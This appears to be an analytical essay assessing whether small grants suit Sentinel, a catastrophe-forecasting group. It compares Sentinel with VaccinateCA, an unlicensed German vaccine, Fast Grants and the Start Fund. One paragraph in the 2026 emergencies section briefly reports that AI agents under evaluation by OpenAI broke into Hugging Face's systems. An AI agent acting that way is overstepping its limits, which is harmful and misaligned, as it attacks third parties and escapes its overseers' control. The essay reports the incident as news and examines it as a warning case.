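Even a very good Brier score would be weak evidence of how well Sentinel warns of catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores on that question differ by 0.0024, which is too small to notice in an average over hundreds of ordinary questions, though the two forecasts might justify very different preparations. Sentinel could publish a more useful record by listing every alarm it has raised, with the date, what happened next, and when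 official bodies or major newspapers raised the same alarm.

### Readers, and what they do with the brief

The founders think a newsletter could change what happens in a crisis. Sentinel hopes to build a reputation and an audience in quiet times, then use both when it becomes convinced of a danger before most people are. The founders cite *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay Jacob Falkovich wrote at the start of the COVID pandemic. They think it mattered because Falkovich used his reputation to give readers permission to take the virus seriously.

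The brief grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later. Thirty-nine of them pay, although nothing is behind a paywall, and they contribute a total of $26,100 a year, or about $670 each. That covers nearly a third of the forecasters' wages. The founders see the payments as proof that readers value the brief. Readers surely do, but those who pay this much without having to are acting more like donors than customers.

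Sentinel also says that it has readers in the US government and at leading AI companies, and that its forecasters are split about evenly between left and right. That political balance may help a warning reach people who distrust the usual sources. All of this could make a future warning more effective, but it doesn't show whether the brief has changed anyone's decisions so far.

JS Denain, who donated in the 2024 crowdfunding and read the brief every week, thought all the value he had received came from learning interesting things and none from making different decisions. He did expect that if bird flu became bad enough for him to act, he would hear about it earlier because of Sentinel. No reader seems to have publicly described a decision that the brief changed.

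Denain's expectation is a reasonable defence, since a smoke alarm is also useless on most days. The defence would be more convincing with examples from smaller emergencies, such as an organisation that ordered supplies or cancelled travel because of a brief. Surveying readers would cost very little and might produce some.

Small sums buy a lot in this work. Sentinel pays a junior developer $3,000 a month, so $50,000 covers more than a year of their work. Another $50,000 would pay for one shallow scan of about 100,000 Reddit discussion groups, at 50 cents each, for early signs of new diseases, AI incidents or unrest. The founders think cheaper AI models can do the first pass. They also say they have not reached diminishing returns on their forecasters' time. This is plausible for a team of five part-timers, but the founders would have an incentive to say it even if it were false.

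### The response team

The response team's only reported trial was during Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Sempere mentioned it in his Manifund update but didn't describe what the team did or learned. He felt much better about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or even two weeks ahead than about responding to it.

By July 2024 the team had nine members and had changed its idea of a good reservist. On a recruiting page, *Emergency response team*, Sentinel said it was looking for "capable strays", independent people who could switch quickly to something new, perhaps because they had no traditional job. Freedom to travel, extra languages and a wide network would help. Recruiting such people avoids having to persuade employers to release staff at two days' notice. But the people who can phone a minister or get into a laboratory often have traditional jobs, so a team of strays would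 need some other way to get that access.

That September, Sentinel still stated on its website that it "deploys emergency response teams". In the crowdfunding comments that autumn, someone who had considered joining such a team asked what infrastructure and procedures it had. Sur replied that there were no operational documents yet, only the weekly minutes and a Slack workspace for alerts and coordination. In its budget for the following year, Sentinel planned for 20 reservists and reports on three real interventions.

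Sentinel's founders "de-emphasized" response in 2025, citing a lack of money. In July 2026 Sentinel described itself as a foresight team, with a "somewhat inactive" response team of nine people, including both founders. It had also replaced an unlicensed German COVID vaccine with a famine early-warning network in its list of inspirations.

### Why response lost out to forecasting

A lack of money is only part of the explanation. In *Forecasting global disasters*, his application to ACX Grants, Sempere (2025) wrote that the group had moved towards foresight and automated tools "essentially due to funder apetite" (his spelling), meaning that donors were more willing to pay for forecasting than for response.

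Most supporters who commented on the 2024 crowdfunding praised the weekly brief, and several called it their main or best source of news. Jaime Sevilla, who runs the AI research group Epoch, was more cautious about rapid response but willing to bet on Sempere. Only Robert Cousineau said he was giving mainly for the response team. The preference for the brief makes sense because donors can read it every Monday and judge its quality, but they have almost nothing by which to judge a response team until there is an emergency.

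This weakens one of the main arguments for having many small backers. In 2024 Sempere wrote that he leaned towards a smaller project that could last more or less forever over a larger one that "lives or dies" by a large funder's word. He was unsure, and asked readers whether this was a good way to think. ALERT's fate supports him, and Sentinel has outlived it. But small donors have preferences too, and when most of them like the same half of a project, they can reshape it as thoroughly as a foundation could. Sempere has also moved away from his 2024 position, since by 2025 he was trying to raise about $1.5 million.

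The lack of drills is hard to attribute entirely to funders, because Sentinel also had some choice. Its 2024 plan set aside $50,000 a year for response (before overheads) in a total budget of about $346,000. It came fairly close to that total, and by late 2025 it had $700,000 in the bank, yet it had not run the drills, which would have cost $45,000. Some of the money may have been restricted, since donors can choose which part of the work to support. Otherwise the founders must have judged, perhaps rightly, that another forecaster or programmer was worth more than a first serious test of the response team.

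The plan they priced in November 2025 would rebuild the response side almost from nothing:

| Item | Price | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | $130,000 | Software, plus a year of running costs |
| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year | A full-time organiser for training and advance agreements |
| Deployment fund | $100,000 | Cash that the team can spend within 24 hours |
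| Drills | $45,000 | Three exercises, with pay for the participants |

The alert system would largely replace the reserve team, which the founders had come to see as too limited and hard to expand. Anyone could sign up for warnings by text message, phone or other channels, listing their skills and contacts as they did so. In a crisis, Sentinel could search the list for, say, a virologist who speaks French. This would gather far more people than a committee choosing reservists one at a time. However, a stranger who once filled in a form is much less likely to respond than a reservist who has trained with the team, and the founders don't estimate how many people on the list would.

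Apart from the drills, a donor with $50,000 could pay for half of the deployment fund. Even half would be useful, because it could cover a translator, some protective equipment or the sequencing of an unknown virus before anyone else had approved the expense. Epidemic Forecasting could have used such a reserve in June 2020. But half an alert system may be useless, and half a year's salary is unlikely to attract the exceptional organiser the founders want.

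A donor who doesn't want $50,000 to sit in an account could promise to send it within a day of a request, and meanwhile pay for the drills. The drills would at least show how many of the nine members respond, how quickly they agree on a plan and whether they do anything useful. The first drill could cost as little as $15,000.

### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit thinks Sentinel's forecasting is good but calls its response team "negative in expectation", meaning he expects it to do more harm than good on average. He would donate only if Sentinel had to spend his money on scanning for risks. He said this in a short exchange of comments and gave no reasons, so any argument behind his view has to be reconstructed.

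He may doubt that forecasters are the right people to lead a response. He had hinted at this under the ALERT proposal, and Sempere sits on both of Sentinel's teams. He may also worry about a small group that acts without permission before it has practised together. Sentinel's founders say they want "fast, permissionless action". In a confused situation, such a team could spread a false alarm or take up the time of officials already dealing with the problem. Or he may think a weak team keeps out a stronger one, because funders assume somebody already covers emergency response.

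Kulveit has an interest in this argument, since he has said he could build a new ALERT himself, but each of these worries is plausible regardless. An inactive team is unlikely to raise a false alarm, though it can still discourage competitors. A team revived by a small grant, with no full-time leader and little practice, is more likely to blunder. If Kulveit is right, small grants for response could be worse than no funding, and it would make sense either to fund a properly trained team or not to fund response at all.

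The founders had already answered a milder version of the objection, from early sceptics who thought Sentinel should stick to foresight. They conceded that the response team was unproven and said they wanted to test it, but two years later that test has barely begun. They argued that a team working next to the forecasters can start sooner and can recruit people with the right skills as a particular risk grows. They also trust talented independents over emergency professionals when the threat is new, since the professionals may be too used to floods and earthquakes. This is a fair case for keeping detection and response together, but it doesn't address the possibility of harm.

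### The emergencies of 2026

An Ebola outbreak in 2026 was a hard test of the established system. On 5 May the World Health Organization received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. Rapid response teams investigated, and on 15 May a national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed a form of Ebola, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). *Report Ebola update 20-05-2026* (2026), by researchers from Imperial College London and several Congolese institutes, analysed the outbreak as of 20 May, when there were 516 suspected cases.

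Sentinel follows outbreaks, but it is unclear how early it warned its readers about this one or whether its response team did anything. A small group abroad probably could not have done much to improve the response in the first ten days, because identifying the illness required investigators on the spot and a laboratory with samples.

Early detection did not stop the outbreak, though. By 20 August the country had 3,575 confirmed cases and 2,557 confirmed deaths, according to PandemiX Center's *Pandemiology Watch* (2026). Much went wrong after the alarm, so outsiders who could hire translators or send equipment at a day's notice may well have been useful. But health agencies and aid groups already do this work on a much larger scale, so a new team would first have had to find work they were leaving undone.

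In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later (Fortune, 2026). The company found the intrusion itself, through an AI-assisted monitoring system that connected suspicious signals in its security data (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Its staff then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident in late August (Kahn, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

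Sentinel's forecasters had been discussing AI-assisted hacking since at least April, so a reader of their brief would have been less surprised by the attack than most. But the warning was too general to show Hugging Face where to look. The attack also resembled, on a small scale, a scenario Donald Hobson had raised as an objection to ALERT, in which an AI incident happens so fast that outsiders learn of it only after it is over. More money would not have given Sentinel earlier notice, because the evidence was in Hugging Face's private security records.

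## VaccinateCA and the Lübeck vaccine, two improvised pandemic responses

Sentinel has barely tested its own response team, so its case for having one rests largely on what other people have done. Its 2024 appeal to small donors on Manifund named three inspirations: VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that told Californians where to find COVID vaccines; the Lübeck vaccine, a German businessman's own product, which he gave out without a licence; and World Central Kitchen, which feeds people after disasters. At least one supporter, Luis Costigan, found this persuasive, commenting that VaccinateCA seemed to have achieved a great deal and that there were probably many more such cases.

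Unlike World Central Kitchen, which is a large, established charity, VaccinateCA and the Lübeck vaccine began as improvisations by people with no official mandate. Sentinel's founders call this "permissionless" action.

### Finding vaccine by telephone

In mid-January 2021, California reported to the federal government that it had used 27% of the vaccine doses it had received, which put it 49th in the country. Late reporting may explain part of that low figure. But eligible people were phoning dozens of clinics and pharmacies without finding a dose, while other pharmacies had doses that nobody had asked for. Vials reached providers through several supply chains, and no office had a full list of who held them.

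Patrick McKenzie, an American living in Japan who worked for the payments company Stripe, tweeted that somebody should build a website listing vaccine doses, and offered to pay for the servers. Karl Yang read the tweet, opened a chat server and invited friends from the technology industry, and about ten of them worked through the night. The next day about 70 volunteers made 125 calls and found 24 sites with vaccine. McKenzie later told the story in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

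VaccinateCA's method relied on pharmacists, who answer the phone, manage their own stock and can legally give the injection. McKenzie tested it by calling a San Francisco pharmacy and asking whether a 65-year-old could get a vaccine there. The pharmacist answered without asking who he was. Volunteers then asked other providers similar questions and entered the answers in a shared table, which updated the public website within minutes.

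McKenzie estimated that 60 call-centre workers could call every pharmacy in California daily, since the state had about 6,000 pharmacies and one worker could reach about 100 a day. Twenty workers could call them all every three days, but the information would then be a day and a half old on average.

Calling also exposed mistakes that no official had noticed. A pharmacist in San Bernardino County told a volunteer to book through the county's website, and the volunteer replied that he had never seen her chain listed there. None of the chain's 13 pharmacies in the county had received any appointments. The pharmacist called the county, which fixed the error within about half an hour. The group estimated that the fix freed more than 500 doses.

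| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | First calls and first published results |
| Day 8 | The coordinators make McKenzie chief executive; a company lends its call centre for a few weeks |
| Day 12 | The call centre starts, and soon brings the total above 500 calls a day |
| Day 47 | Google begins showing the group's data to people in California |
| Day 115 | The group tracks more than 75,000 locations across the United States |
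| End of June | It lets its paid staff go |
| About day 200 | It switches off its data feeds |

### What the first $20,000 paid for

VaccinateCA's first funding was $20,000 of McKenzie's savings, on a prepaid card whose details he posted in the group's chat. It paid for servers and software, and the labour was free. That was enough to show that the method worked, so VaccinateCA is an example of a useful project started with a sum in the small-grant range.

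On the sixth day, McKenzie wrote a memo proposing a proper organisation with employees and a few million dollars. He expected volunteers to tire of phoning pharmacies within days, and thought a call centre would cost at least $100,000. A $50,000 grant would not have covered this next stage. The borrowed call centre made the calls while he looked for money, and he eventually raised about $1.2 million. Roughly half paid a staff of about ten, and the rest paid for commercial call centres.

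A stranger's $20,000 would have made little difference to VaccinateCA, because McKenzie had savings, a large online following and friends who ran technology companies. He calls it about as privileged as a new charity could be in its access to funders. Similar projects in other states had fewer advantages. VaccinateNJ was short of resources and its volunteers were exhausted, and a middle-school student ran the Illinois project. A small grant might have helped these projects more, although they would probably have reached fewer people than VaccinateCA.

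Raising the rest of the money was slow even for someone with McKenzie's contacts. Some donors agreed after a short email or a single call. Others put the group through weeks or months of applications, and one eventually declined because VaccinateCA would leave no lasting institution behind, although it had always meant to close when the work was done. McKenzie estimates that he spent about half his time between day 8 and day 160 on funders and paperwork, the equivalent of eleven weeks.

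Some donors could give only to IRS-recognised charities. After McKenzie showed the IRS a written pledge that depended on its decision, it recognised VaccinateCA in just over three weeks, instead of the usual three to six months. Like ALERT, VaccinateCA found that it could not count on promised grants. In June, funders who thought the vaccine shortage was over told McKenzie they would redirect grants they had promised. He had planned to continue until the end of August, and had to let the staff go two months early.

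### The claim that it saved thousands of lives

McKenzie says the group helped healthcare providers save "many thousands of lives". His calculation starts from a rule of thumb for the early months of vaccination:

lives saved = doses × days sooner × 0.0001

In other words, giving 10,000 people a dose one day sooner saves one life. If the San Bernardino correction got 500 people their dose ten days sooner, that is 5,000 dose-days, or half a life. The larger claim needs far more acceleration than that. McKenzie hoped to find other errors this dramatic on a large scale, but didn't.

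Almost all of the claimed benefit must therefore come from Google and the other large publishers that used the data. McKenzie believes the partnership with Google sped up vaccination by "many millions of dose-days". By his rule, ten million dose-days would save 1,000 lives, so his estimate is at least as consistent with hundreds of lives saved as with many thousands. Saving 2,000 lives would take 20 million dose-days, or vaccinating five million people four days sooner.

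The rule may also overstate the effect. While vaccine is scarce, a person who finds a dose sooner may take one that somebody else would have had the same day. Only doses that would otherwise have sat unused, or gone to people at lower risk, save additional lives. Many doses were clearly unused in January, but this is less certain for later months. The rule also fits the period when the oldest people were getting their first doses, but Google began using the data on 2 March, and the national expansion came later still. McKenzie himself writes, in a passage about other countries, that a community's first doses save hundreds of times as many lives as the same number given months into a campaign.

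Google's account is more solid evidence, though it comes through McKenzie. Google told potential funders that it had reliable information on 127 Californian sites and that VaccinateCA had added about 5,000 more. This is a good sign that the group filled a real gap, but it isn't direct evidence about deaths, and the estimate of lives saved is McKenzie's own. A better test would compare how quickly pharmacies used their doses before and after the group listed them. Oregon might have been a good place to try this, because the group expanded there around day 50 with no publicity.

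VaccinateCA could still have been an excellent use of money even if the claimed number of lives saved is far too high. If it saved only 20 lives, it cost $60,000 per life, not counting the volunteers' time. American regulators routinely accept costs of millions of dollars to prevent one death.

### Forming a team before or during a crisis

VaccinateCA is an awkward model for a standing response team because seventy people joined it overnight, without a retainer, a drill or a list of reservists. Epidemic Forecasting also formed after its crisis began. If capable people volunteer as soon as an emergency is obvious, a donor might do better to keep the money until then.

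But VaccinateCA also started late. US regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, and governments had been planning distribution for most of that year. A team already watching the rollout could have started ringing pharmacies as soon as the first doses reached them, when each day mattered most. The start also depended on luck, since Yang happened to see the tweet and know the right people. We don't know how many useful teams never formed because the right person missed a message or had no savings.

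The volunteers' skills and contacts are harder to buy in advance. Some knew how call centres work, others had experience in public relations, and one came from a political organisation and recruited many of her former colleagues. A reserve chosen years earlier for expertise in pandemics might have had none of these advantages. This favours Sentinel's newer plan, a large searchable list of people, over a small fixed team.

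The slowest part of VaccinateCA was the legal and financial work, which is fairly easy to prepare in advance. A company, a fiscal sponsor, draft contracts and a few donors who had agreed to decide within a day would have saved McKenzie weeks. The same preparation would have let Epidemic Forecasting accept the grant it lost in 2020. This preparation would probably cost less than $50,000, and it doesn't require anyone to guess what the next emergency will be. Both groups' experience therefore supports preparing the paperwork more than it supports paying people to be on standby.

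The vaccine rollout lasted for months, which gave volunteers time to learn on the job. In an emergency that lasts three days, a team would need to have practised already. It might also find nothing useful to do, a doubt that ALERT never resolved.

### Winfried Stöcker's vaccine

Winfried Stöcker is a doctor who founded the diagnostics company Euroimmun and owns the airport in Lübeck, in northern Germany. He told a court that he had discovered his vaccine in autumn 2020 and tried it on himself and his family. According to taz's *Rechter Multimillionär siegt vor Gericht*, he said that Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, reported him to the authorities when he sought approval.

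Stöcker separately ordered the vaccine's three components: a saline solution, a carrier substance and an antigen (the part the immune system learns to recognise). His lawyer, Wolfgang Kubicki, described it as a modified flu vaccine and contrasted it with the newer mRNA vaccines. A familiar design doesn't show that a new product is safe or effective, though it may be a reason to expect fewer surprises.

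On 27 November 2021, police found a crowd at the airport on a day with no scheduled flights. People had heard about the vaccination event from acquaintances and received boarding passes at the door. Stöcker explained the vaccine to the group, each person signed a form accepting responsibility for any side effects, and two retired doctors gave the injections. They had vaccinated about a hundred people when the police stopped the event. By then, licensed vaccines had been in use in Germany for about eleven months, so the event is much harder to defend as an emergency measure than a trial in autumn 2020 would have been.

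Neither Stöcker's test on his family nor the airport event could show whether the vaccine prevented COVID, because neither had a comparison group. They could not show much about safety either. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a hundred people that is 3%, far too high for a vaccine meant for healthy people, and even this limit assumes that someone checks on all of them afterwards.

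Kubicki told the court that the vaccine had harmed nobody, but a 74-year-old doctor testified that a friend, also a doctor, had ordered it online and injected himself. Twelve days later the friend had two severe strokes, and he still needs constant care. The witness also mentioned a study linking the vaccine to this kind of blood clot. The court disregarded the case because one case can't show that the vaccine caused the strokes and no one had investigated the cause at the time. But the lack of an investigation also undermines Kubicki's claim that the vaccine harmed nobody.

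### What the German courts decided

At his first trial, Stöcker said that the emergency had obliged him, as a doctor, to help. The judge found that he had deliberately put an unapproved medicine into circulation, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Euroimmun's founder Stöcker faces a fine of 250,000 euros*. In June 2024 the court fined him 250,000 euros.

The regional court in Lübeck acquitted him on appeal in May 2026. It agreed that the vaccine was an unapproved medicine, but decided that he had not placed it on the market. MOPO's *Corona-Spritze ohne Zulassung* explains that placing it on the market would have required giving other people free control of it, for example by letting the two doctors take supplies back to their practices. Instead, his staff mixed the ingredients and handed the doctors filled syringes for immediate use.

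Giving the injections would have been a crime only if the medicine was "questionable", which in German law means roughly that there are good scientific grounds to suspect that it does unacceptable harm. The court found no sign of this. However, such grounds are unlikely to exist for a medicine that nobody has studied properly, so the finding is weak evidence that the vaccine was safe. The judge still told Stöcker that there are rules people have to follow.

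Prosecutors challenged the acquittal later that month (SAT.1 REGIONAL, *Revision im Prozess um Corona-Impfaktion eingelegt*, 2026). On 7 October 2026 the higher regional court set it aside, and the regional court in Lübeck must now assess the event again (n-tv, *Impfaktion am Lübecker Flughafen*, 2026). The higher court found several legal errors in the acquittal but expressly left open whether Stöcker is guilty, according to the aviation site airliners.de (*OLG hebt Freispruch für Winfried Stöcker nach Impfaktion am Lübecker Flughafen auf*). A different panel of judges will hear the case, so the legality of the event is still unsettled almost five years later.

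### What a donor could know in advance

A donor who wanted to support people like McKenzie and avoid people like Stöcker could not have relied on the usual signs of a good founder. Both men thought the authorities were failing, felt a duty to act and quickly found capable helpers. Stöcker had the better credentials. He was a doctor with a successful laboratory business, and he was working on a medical product, while none of VaccinateCA's coordinators had formal expertise in health policy. A donor who chose between them on ability and relevant experience might well have picked Stöcker.

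Whether mistakes could be undone is a more useful distinction between the two projects. A wrong entry on VaccinateCA's map could send an elderly person on a wasted journey, as a public health official warned at the start, but the group could correct the entry within minutes. It removed any provider that asked to be delisted, and the team had agreed to stop if the government ordered it to. Nobody could withdraw an injection of the Lübeck vaccine, and Stöcker had asked recipients to bear the risk themselves.

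Publishing information is not always so easy to undo, though. A false warning can make people flee a city before anyone can retract it, and hackers can use a security flaw as soon as they read about it. Sentinel's response team would probably issue warnings far more often than it handed out medicines, so it needs rules for publishing information too.

Accurate information can also interfere with public policy. Some officials complained that VaccinateCA's listings made it harder to reserve doses for particular groups. McKenzie thought such reservations led to more deaths and listed the doses anyway. He may have been right, and he argues that secrecy mostly helped people who were already good at working the system. But elected governments had chosen to reserve those doses, and the people who lost a reserved dose had no way to hold him accountable.

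VaccinateCA acted without official permission mainly in its first weeks. The US Constitution protected its right to publish true information, and it sought official cooperation as soon as it could. California gave it an informal line to state officials, and it later exchanged data with the federal vaccine site. Several funders wanted it to expand to another country, but contacts there warned that a local team that embarrassed the government would be arrested and beaten, and the group decided against expanding. A donor to a worldwide emergency fund can't assume that what is safe and legal in California is safe and legal elsewhere.

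Donors to Sentinel's planned deployment fund would give before they knew the emergency or the response. They could still ask what the team would refuse to do, who must approve a payment, who could stop a project after it had started, and who would check what the team told its partners. McKenzie describes carefully measuring out the truth to different parties so that each would commit before the others had. This saved time, but a donor might want somebody outside the team to watch for it.

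Who is responsible can change quickly. At first, VaccinateCA's coordinators could be sued personally. Within a few weeks they had a company with three directors, and they later took on a charity's duty to publish its tax return. Stöcker himself has had to answer for his actions in court. He was also rich enough to need no donors, so a cautious funder could not have stopped him by refusing, which is part of why the unilateralist's curse is hard to prevent. If Sentinel's fund paid for something harmful, the charity's directors would have to answer for the decision, while the donors might have given their money years earlier and known nothing about it.

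One workable rule would let the team pay for phone calls, translators and websites within a day, but require approval from a lawyer and an ethics committee before it paid for anything that goes into a person's body. Such a committee might have delayed a vaccine by weeks in autumn 2020, when none was licensed and one that worked would have been extremely valuable. But a donor worried about that delay could have paid to speed up a lawful trial, which would also have shown whether Stöcker's vaccine worked.

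## Fast Grants and the Start Fund, two larger funds that decide within days

VaccinateCA could spend McKenzie's savings at once, but it waited weeks or months for money from some of its other donors. People who favour small donors often cite experiences like this. However, large funders may be slow for reasons largely unrelated to the size of their grants. Fast Grants and the Start Fund help test whether large grants have to be slow, because both have awarded far more than $50,000 at a time and promised to decide within days. Fast Grants funded COVID research from April 2020, and the Start Fund has funded emergency aid since 2014.

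### How Fast Grants worked

Patrick Collison, the economist Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu came up with Fast Grants. Collison runs Stripe, the company McKenzie worked for. Early in the pandemic, the three found that leading coronavirus researchers were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect existing grants to the new virus. About ten days later they opened a fund at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that already had systems for making quick grants in other fields. They described the results in an essay for the online magazine Future. Cowen announced the essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021).

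The Fast Grants application form took less than half an hour. The founders promised an answer within 48 hours and the money a few days later. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, for work that could help with the pandemic within six months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The fund met its 48-hour deadline in the first round, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to look at the results of earlier work. The founders raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000. All the money had gone out by January 2022, according to Fortune (2023).

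The founders expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the whole programme, a combined four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read every approved application, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two people thought were very much worth funding. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful application, and the founders put the wait for a decision at 200 to 600 days.

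Reviewers could work this fast because other people had already done most of the screening. Applicants had to be principal investigators, scientists who run their own laboratories or research programmes, and already be working on COVID. A university or similar institution had judged each applicant's record before giving them a position, and it would normally receive the grant and keep the accounts. The reviewers gave no formal credit for an institution's name, so the founders were surprised by how much of the money went to the top twenty universities. The name may have influenced the reviewers anyway, since they came from similar places.

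### What the recipients reported

The founders later asked recipients how much their grant had accelerated their work. Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without it, and 32% said it had sped the work up by "a few months". The founders gave no response rate, but press coverage of the survey mentions 81 recipients, about 31% of the number of grants.

If that figure is right, about 52 recipients said their work had depended on the grant. Together, the two answers account for 96% of respondents. Even if every recipient who didn't answer would have gone ahead anyway, those 52 would be a fifth of all the projects, which is still a good result for a fund. The more serious doubt is that they were guessing what they would have done without the money, and few people like to tell a donor that a grant made no difference. The founders thought it quite possible that most of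 the projects would have been funded eventually, and estimated that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner.

The founders could also have made a better comparison. They rejected about 96% of applications, and their software stored the scores, so they could have asked applicants who narrowly missed out whether they did the work anyway, and when.

The best-known project was SalivaDirect, a COVID test that used saliva instead of nasal swabs. Its team at Yale could not get timely funding from the university's School of Public Health. The founders of Fast Grants also say their grants helped increase the sequencing of virus samples in the United States roughly sixfold around the start of 2021.

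Very few of the drug trials planned in the United States took place, typically because university ethics boards and other internal offices were slow to approve them, so the 48-hour funding decision saved these projects almost no time. Ethics boards exist to stop the kind of untested injection that Winfried Stöcker gave at Lübeck airport, and a fund that relies on universities for safety checks has to accept the time those checks take.

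Fast Grants also did nothing to speed up vaccines, as its founders acknowledge. They give some of the credit to three NIH grants, made before 2020, that produced a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein, which Moderna and BioNTech both used. For vaccines, this ordinary, slow funding was worth more than anything paid out during the crisis because it came years earlier. Slow funding could also pay for an emergency team's preparations.

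### How a charity gets money from the Start Fund

The Start Fund belongs to Start Network, a group of aid charities with over 130 members, according to the Scottish Government's *Humanitarian funding review*. Several governments and foundations fund it, and it distributes about £25 million a year. It is meant for small and medium-sized crises that attract little other money, including some that are forecast but haven't begun.

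Start Network's *Start Fund Handbook* (2023) sets out the fund's rules. A member starts the process by sending an alert note, which describes the crisis but doesn't propose a project. The fund's staff pass the note to all the other members, who have up to 24 hours to say whether the fund should respond and with how much. Staff can ask a third party to check the facts.

Within the same 24 hours, a group of member representatives decides whether to release money and how much, up to a guideline of £1 million. Representatives take turns serving for eight weeks at a time. They get the papers one to three hours before meeting remotely for 30 to 60 minutes, according to a Start Fund review of its own decision-making. If the members have already clearly agreed, or the amount is small, staff can decide without a meeting.

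Members then have 24 hours to submit short proposals. On the third day, four to seven people, preferably staff of member charities in the affected country, choose among the proposals. Nobody whose organisation has applied can take part. One participant takes minutes, and the fund shares them with all members, along with an audio recording.

The 72 hours end when the grant is awarded, and payment comes later. The charity signs an award letter, and Save the Children UK, which holds the fund's money, starts the transfer within 24 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays. The charity can charge costs to the grant from the start date in the letter, so it can begin before the money arrives if it has reserves, but a new team with no money has to wait. Activities must reach people within seven days of the start date, and the charity must spend everything within 45 days, or 60 in some cases.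 Start Network also asks members to raise alerts by Wednesday morning if possible, because the selection meeting might otherwise fall on a weekend.

After mudslides in Sierra Leone in August 2017, relief groups secured £355,262 from the Start Fund within two days of asking, according to Devex's *Start Fund among first responders in Sierra Leone mudslides*. In the ten years to April 2024, members raised 804 alerts. According to Start Network's *Start Fund Impact Report 2024*, the fund responded to 582 of them with more than £135 million, or about £232,000 per crisis. Several charities often share an award. In 2022, five shared £250,000 to prepare for wildfires in El Salvador.

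### Evidence on speed and results

The average "disbursement time" over those ten years was 68 hours, slightly better than the promise. But after projects were chosen, it took another 12.9 days on average for the first help to reach anyone affected. If the 68 hours are counted from the alert to the award, as in the promise, people waited almost 16 days in total. Cutting the decision from three days to one would shorten that wait by about an eighth. The saving would matter more for a team that already has staff on the spot.

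These are Start Network's own figures, and some are inconsistent. In the same report, Start Network says it reached over 26 million people and that it got funding to more than 130 million. Neither number measures how much anyone benefited.

Outside evaluators have studied the Start Fund several times. *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP) in Start Fund Processes*, by Fleischer, Cummings and colleagues (2023), is the most relevant study of the drawbacks of acting quickly. They reviewed the documents of 55 projects, interviewed staff from 14 of them and visited communities served by three. They found that the short deadlines somewhat limited local people's participation. Staff said it was hard to design a project with a community when they had to begin within seven days, and most consulted only a few community representatives.

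All 55 projects had several ways for people to complain, but some staff felt that reporting many complaints to donors carried a stigma. This is a problem for any fund that replaces checks before a grant with reports after it, because the people writing the reports may want another grant. Fleischer and colleagues studied accountability, so their work does not show whether the aid was effective.

An earlier evaluation, Start Network's *Start Fund Second Independent Evaluation August 2015* (2015), was meant to determine whether the fund's responses influenced the course of crises. The evaluator visited Sri Lanka and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but, as the report states, did not choose cases at random, so the evaluation is a weak basis for judging the whole fund. The case that the Start Fund decides quickly is therefore much stronger than the case that its speed improves results. Start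 Network's *External Evaluation of the Start Fund Preparedness to Scale-Up* reports that donors saw the fund as a complement to their main channels and supported its growth as long as it performed well in its niche.

### Where the checks went

Fast Grants left many of its checks to universities, and the Start Fund does many of its own before a crisis begins. An outside audit firm assesses every Start Network member and places it in one of three tiers. For one crisis, a charity can receive up to £300,000 if it is in the top tier, up to £100,000 if it is in the middle tier, and nothing if it is in the lowest. An independent evaluation published by Start Network (2023) discussed whether to keep the £100,000 ceiling, which was still in the rules at the end of that year.

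| What a funder wants to know | Fast Grants | Start Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant competent and honest? | A university has already hired them to run research | Auditors have already assessed the charity |
| Is the plan any good? | At least three reviewers read each successful application | Staff of other charities compare the proposals |
| Who keeps the accounts? | Usually the university | The charity, which must allow audits |
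| Could the project do harm? | University ethics boards decide after the award | The charity follows its own safeguards and reports incidents within 48 hours |
| What happened? | A monthly paragraph and freely available papers | A report 30 days after the project ends |

Authority to decide was as important as vetting. The Start Fund's donors have delegated their authority to its members, so they don't need a ministry's permission, even at the weekend. Several people gave Fast Grants more than $1 million each without speaking to the founders. These arrangements resemble the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants.

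### Whether a new team could use either method

Fast Grants would have had to turn VaccinateCA away, because it was a telephone service with no laboratory or principal investigator. Epidemic Forecasting had stronger academic credentials, and some of its members might have qualified. But the money would probably have gone through Oxford, where the team had already lost one grant because of hiring delays. Fast Grants could not change how universities hired, although it let scientists spend its money flexibly on COVID research.

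The Start Fund excludes most new groups too. A member needs an existing programme near the crisis, or a partner that has one. The crisis must normally be in a country eligible for development aid, which rules out California. But an outside group can work as a member's partner. The member checks the partner before submitting a proposal, receives the money and is responsible for how the partner spends it. Fleischer and colleagues found that 52% of the international charities' projects passed some money to local groups in this way.

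This is probably the most practical way to get money quickly to unknown volunteers. It resembles fiscal sponsorship, but the sponsor also works on emergencies and can judge the volunteers' work. Someone still has to know the volunteers well enough to vouch for them, and a team that formed the night before may have no such contact.

Donors could also set up a Start Fund for global catastrophes by vetting a dozen groups in advance and letting them decide on grants together. The selection committee would be hard to fill, because the Start Fund needs at least four people whose organisations haven't applied, and in a field this small most qualified people would be applicants or their friends. Joel Becker, for example, was a friend of Nuño Sempere.

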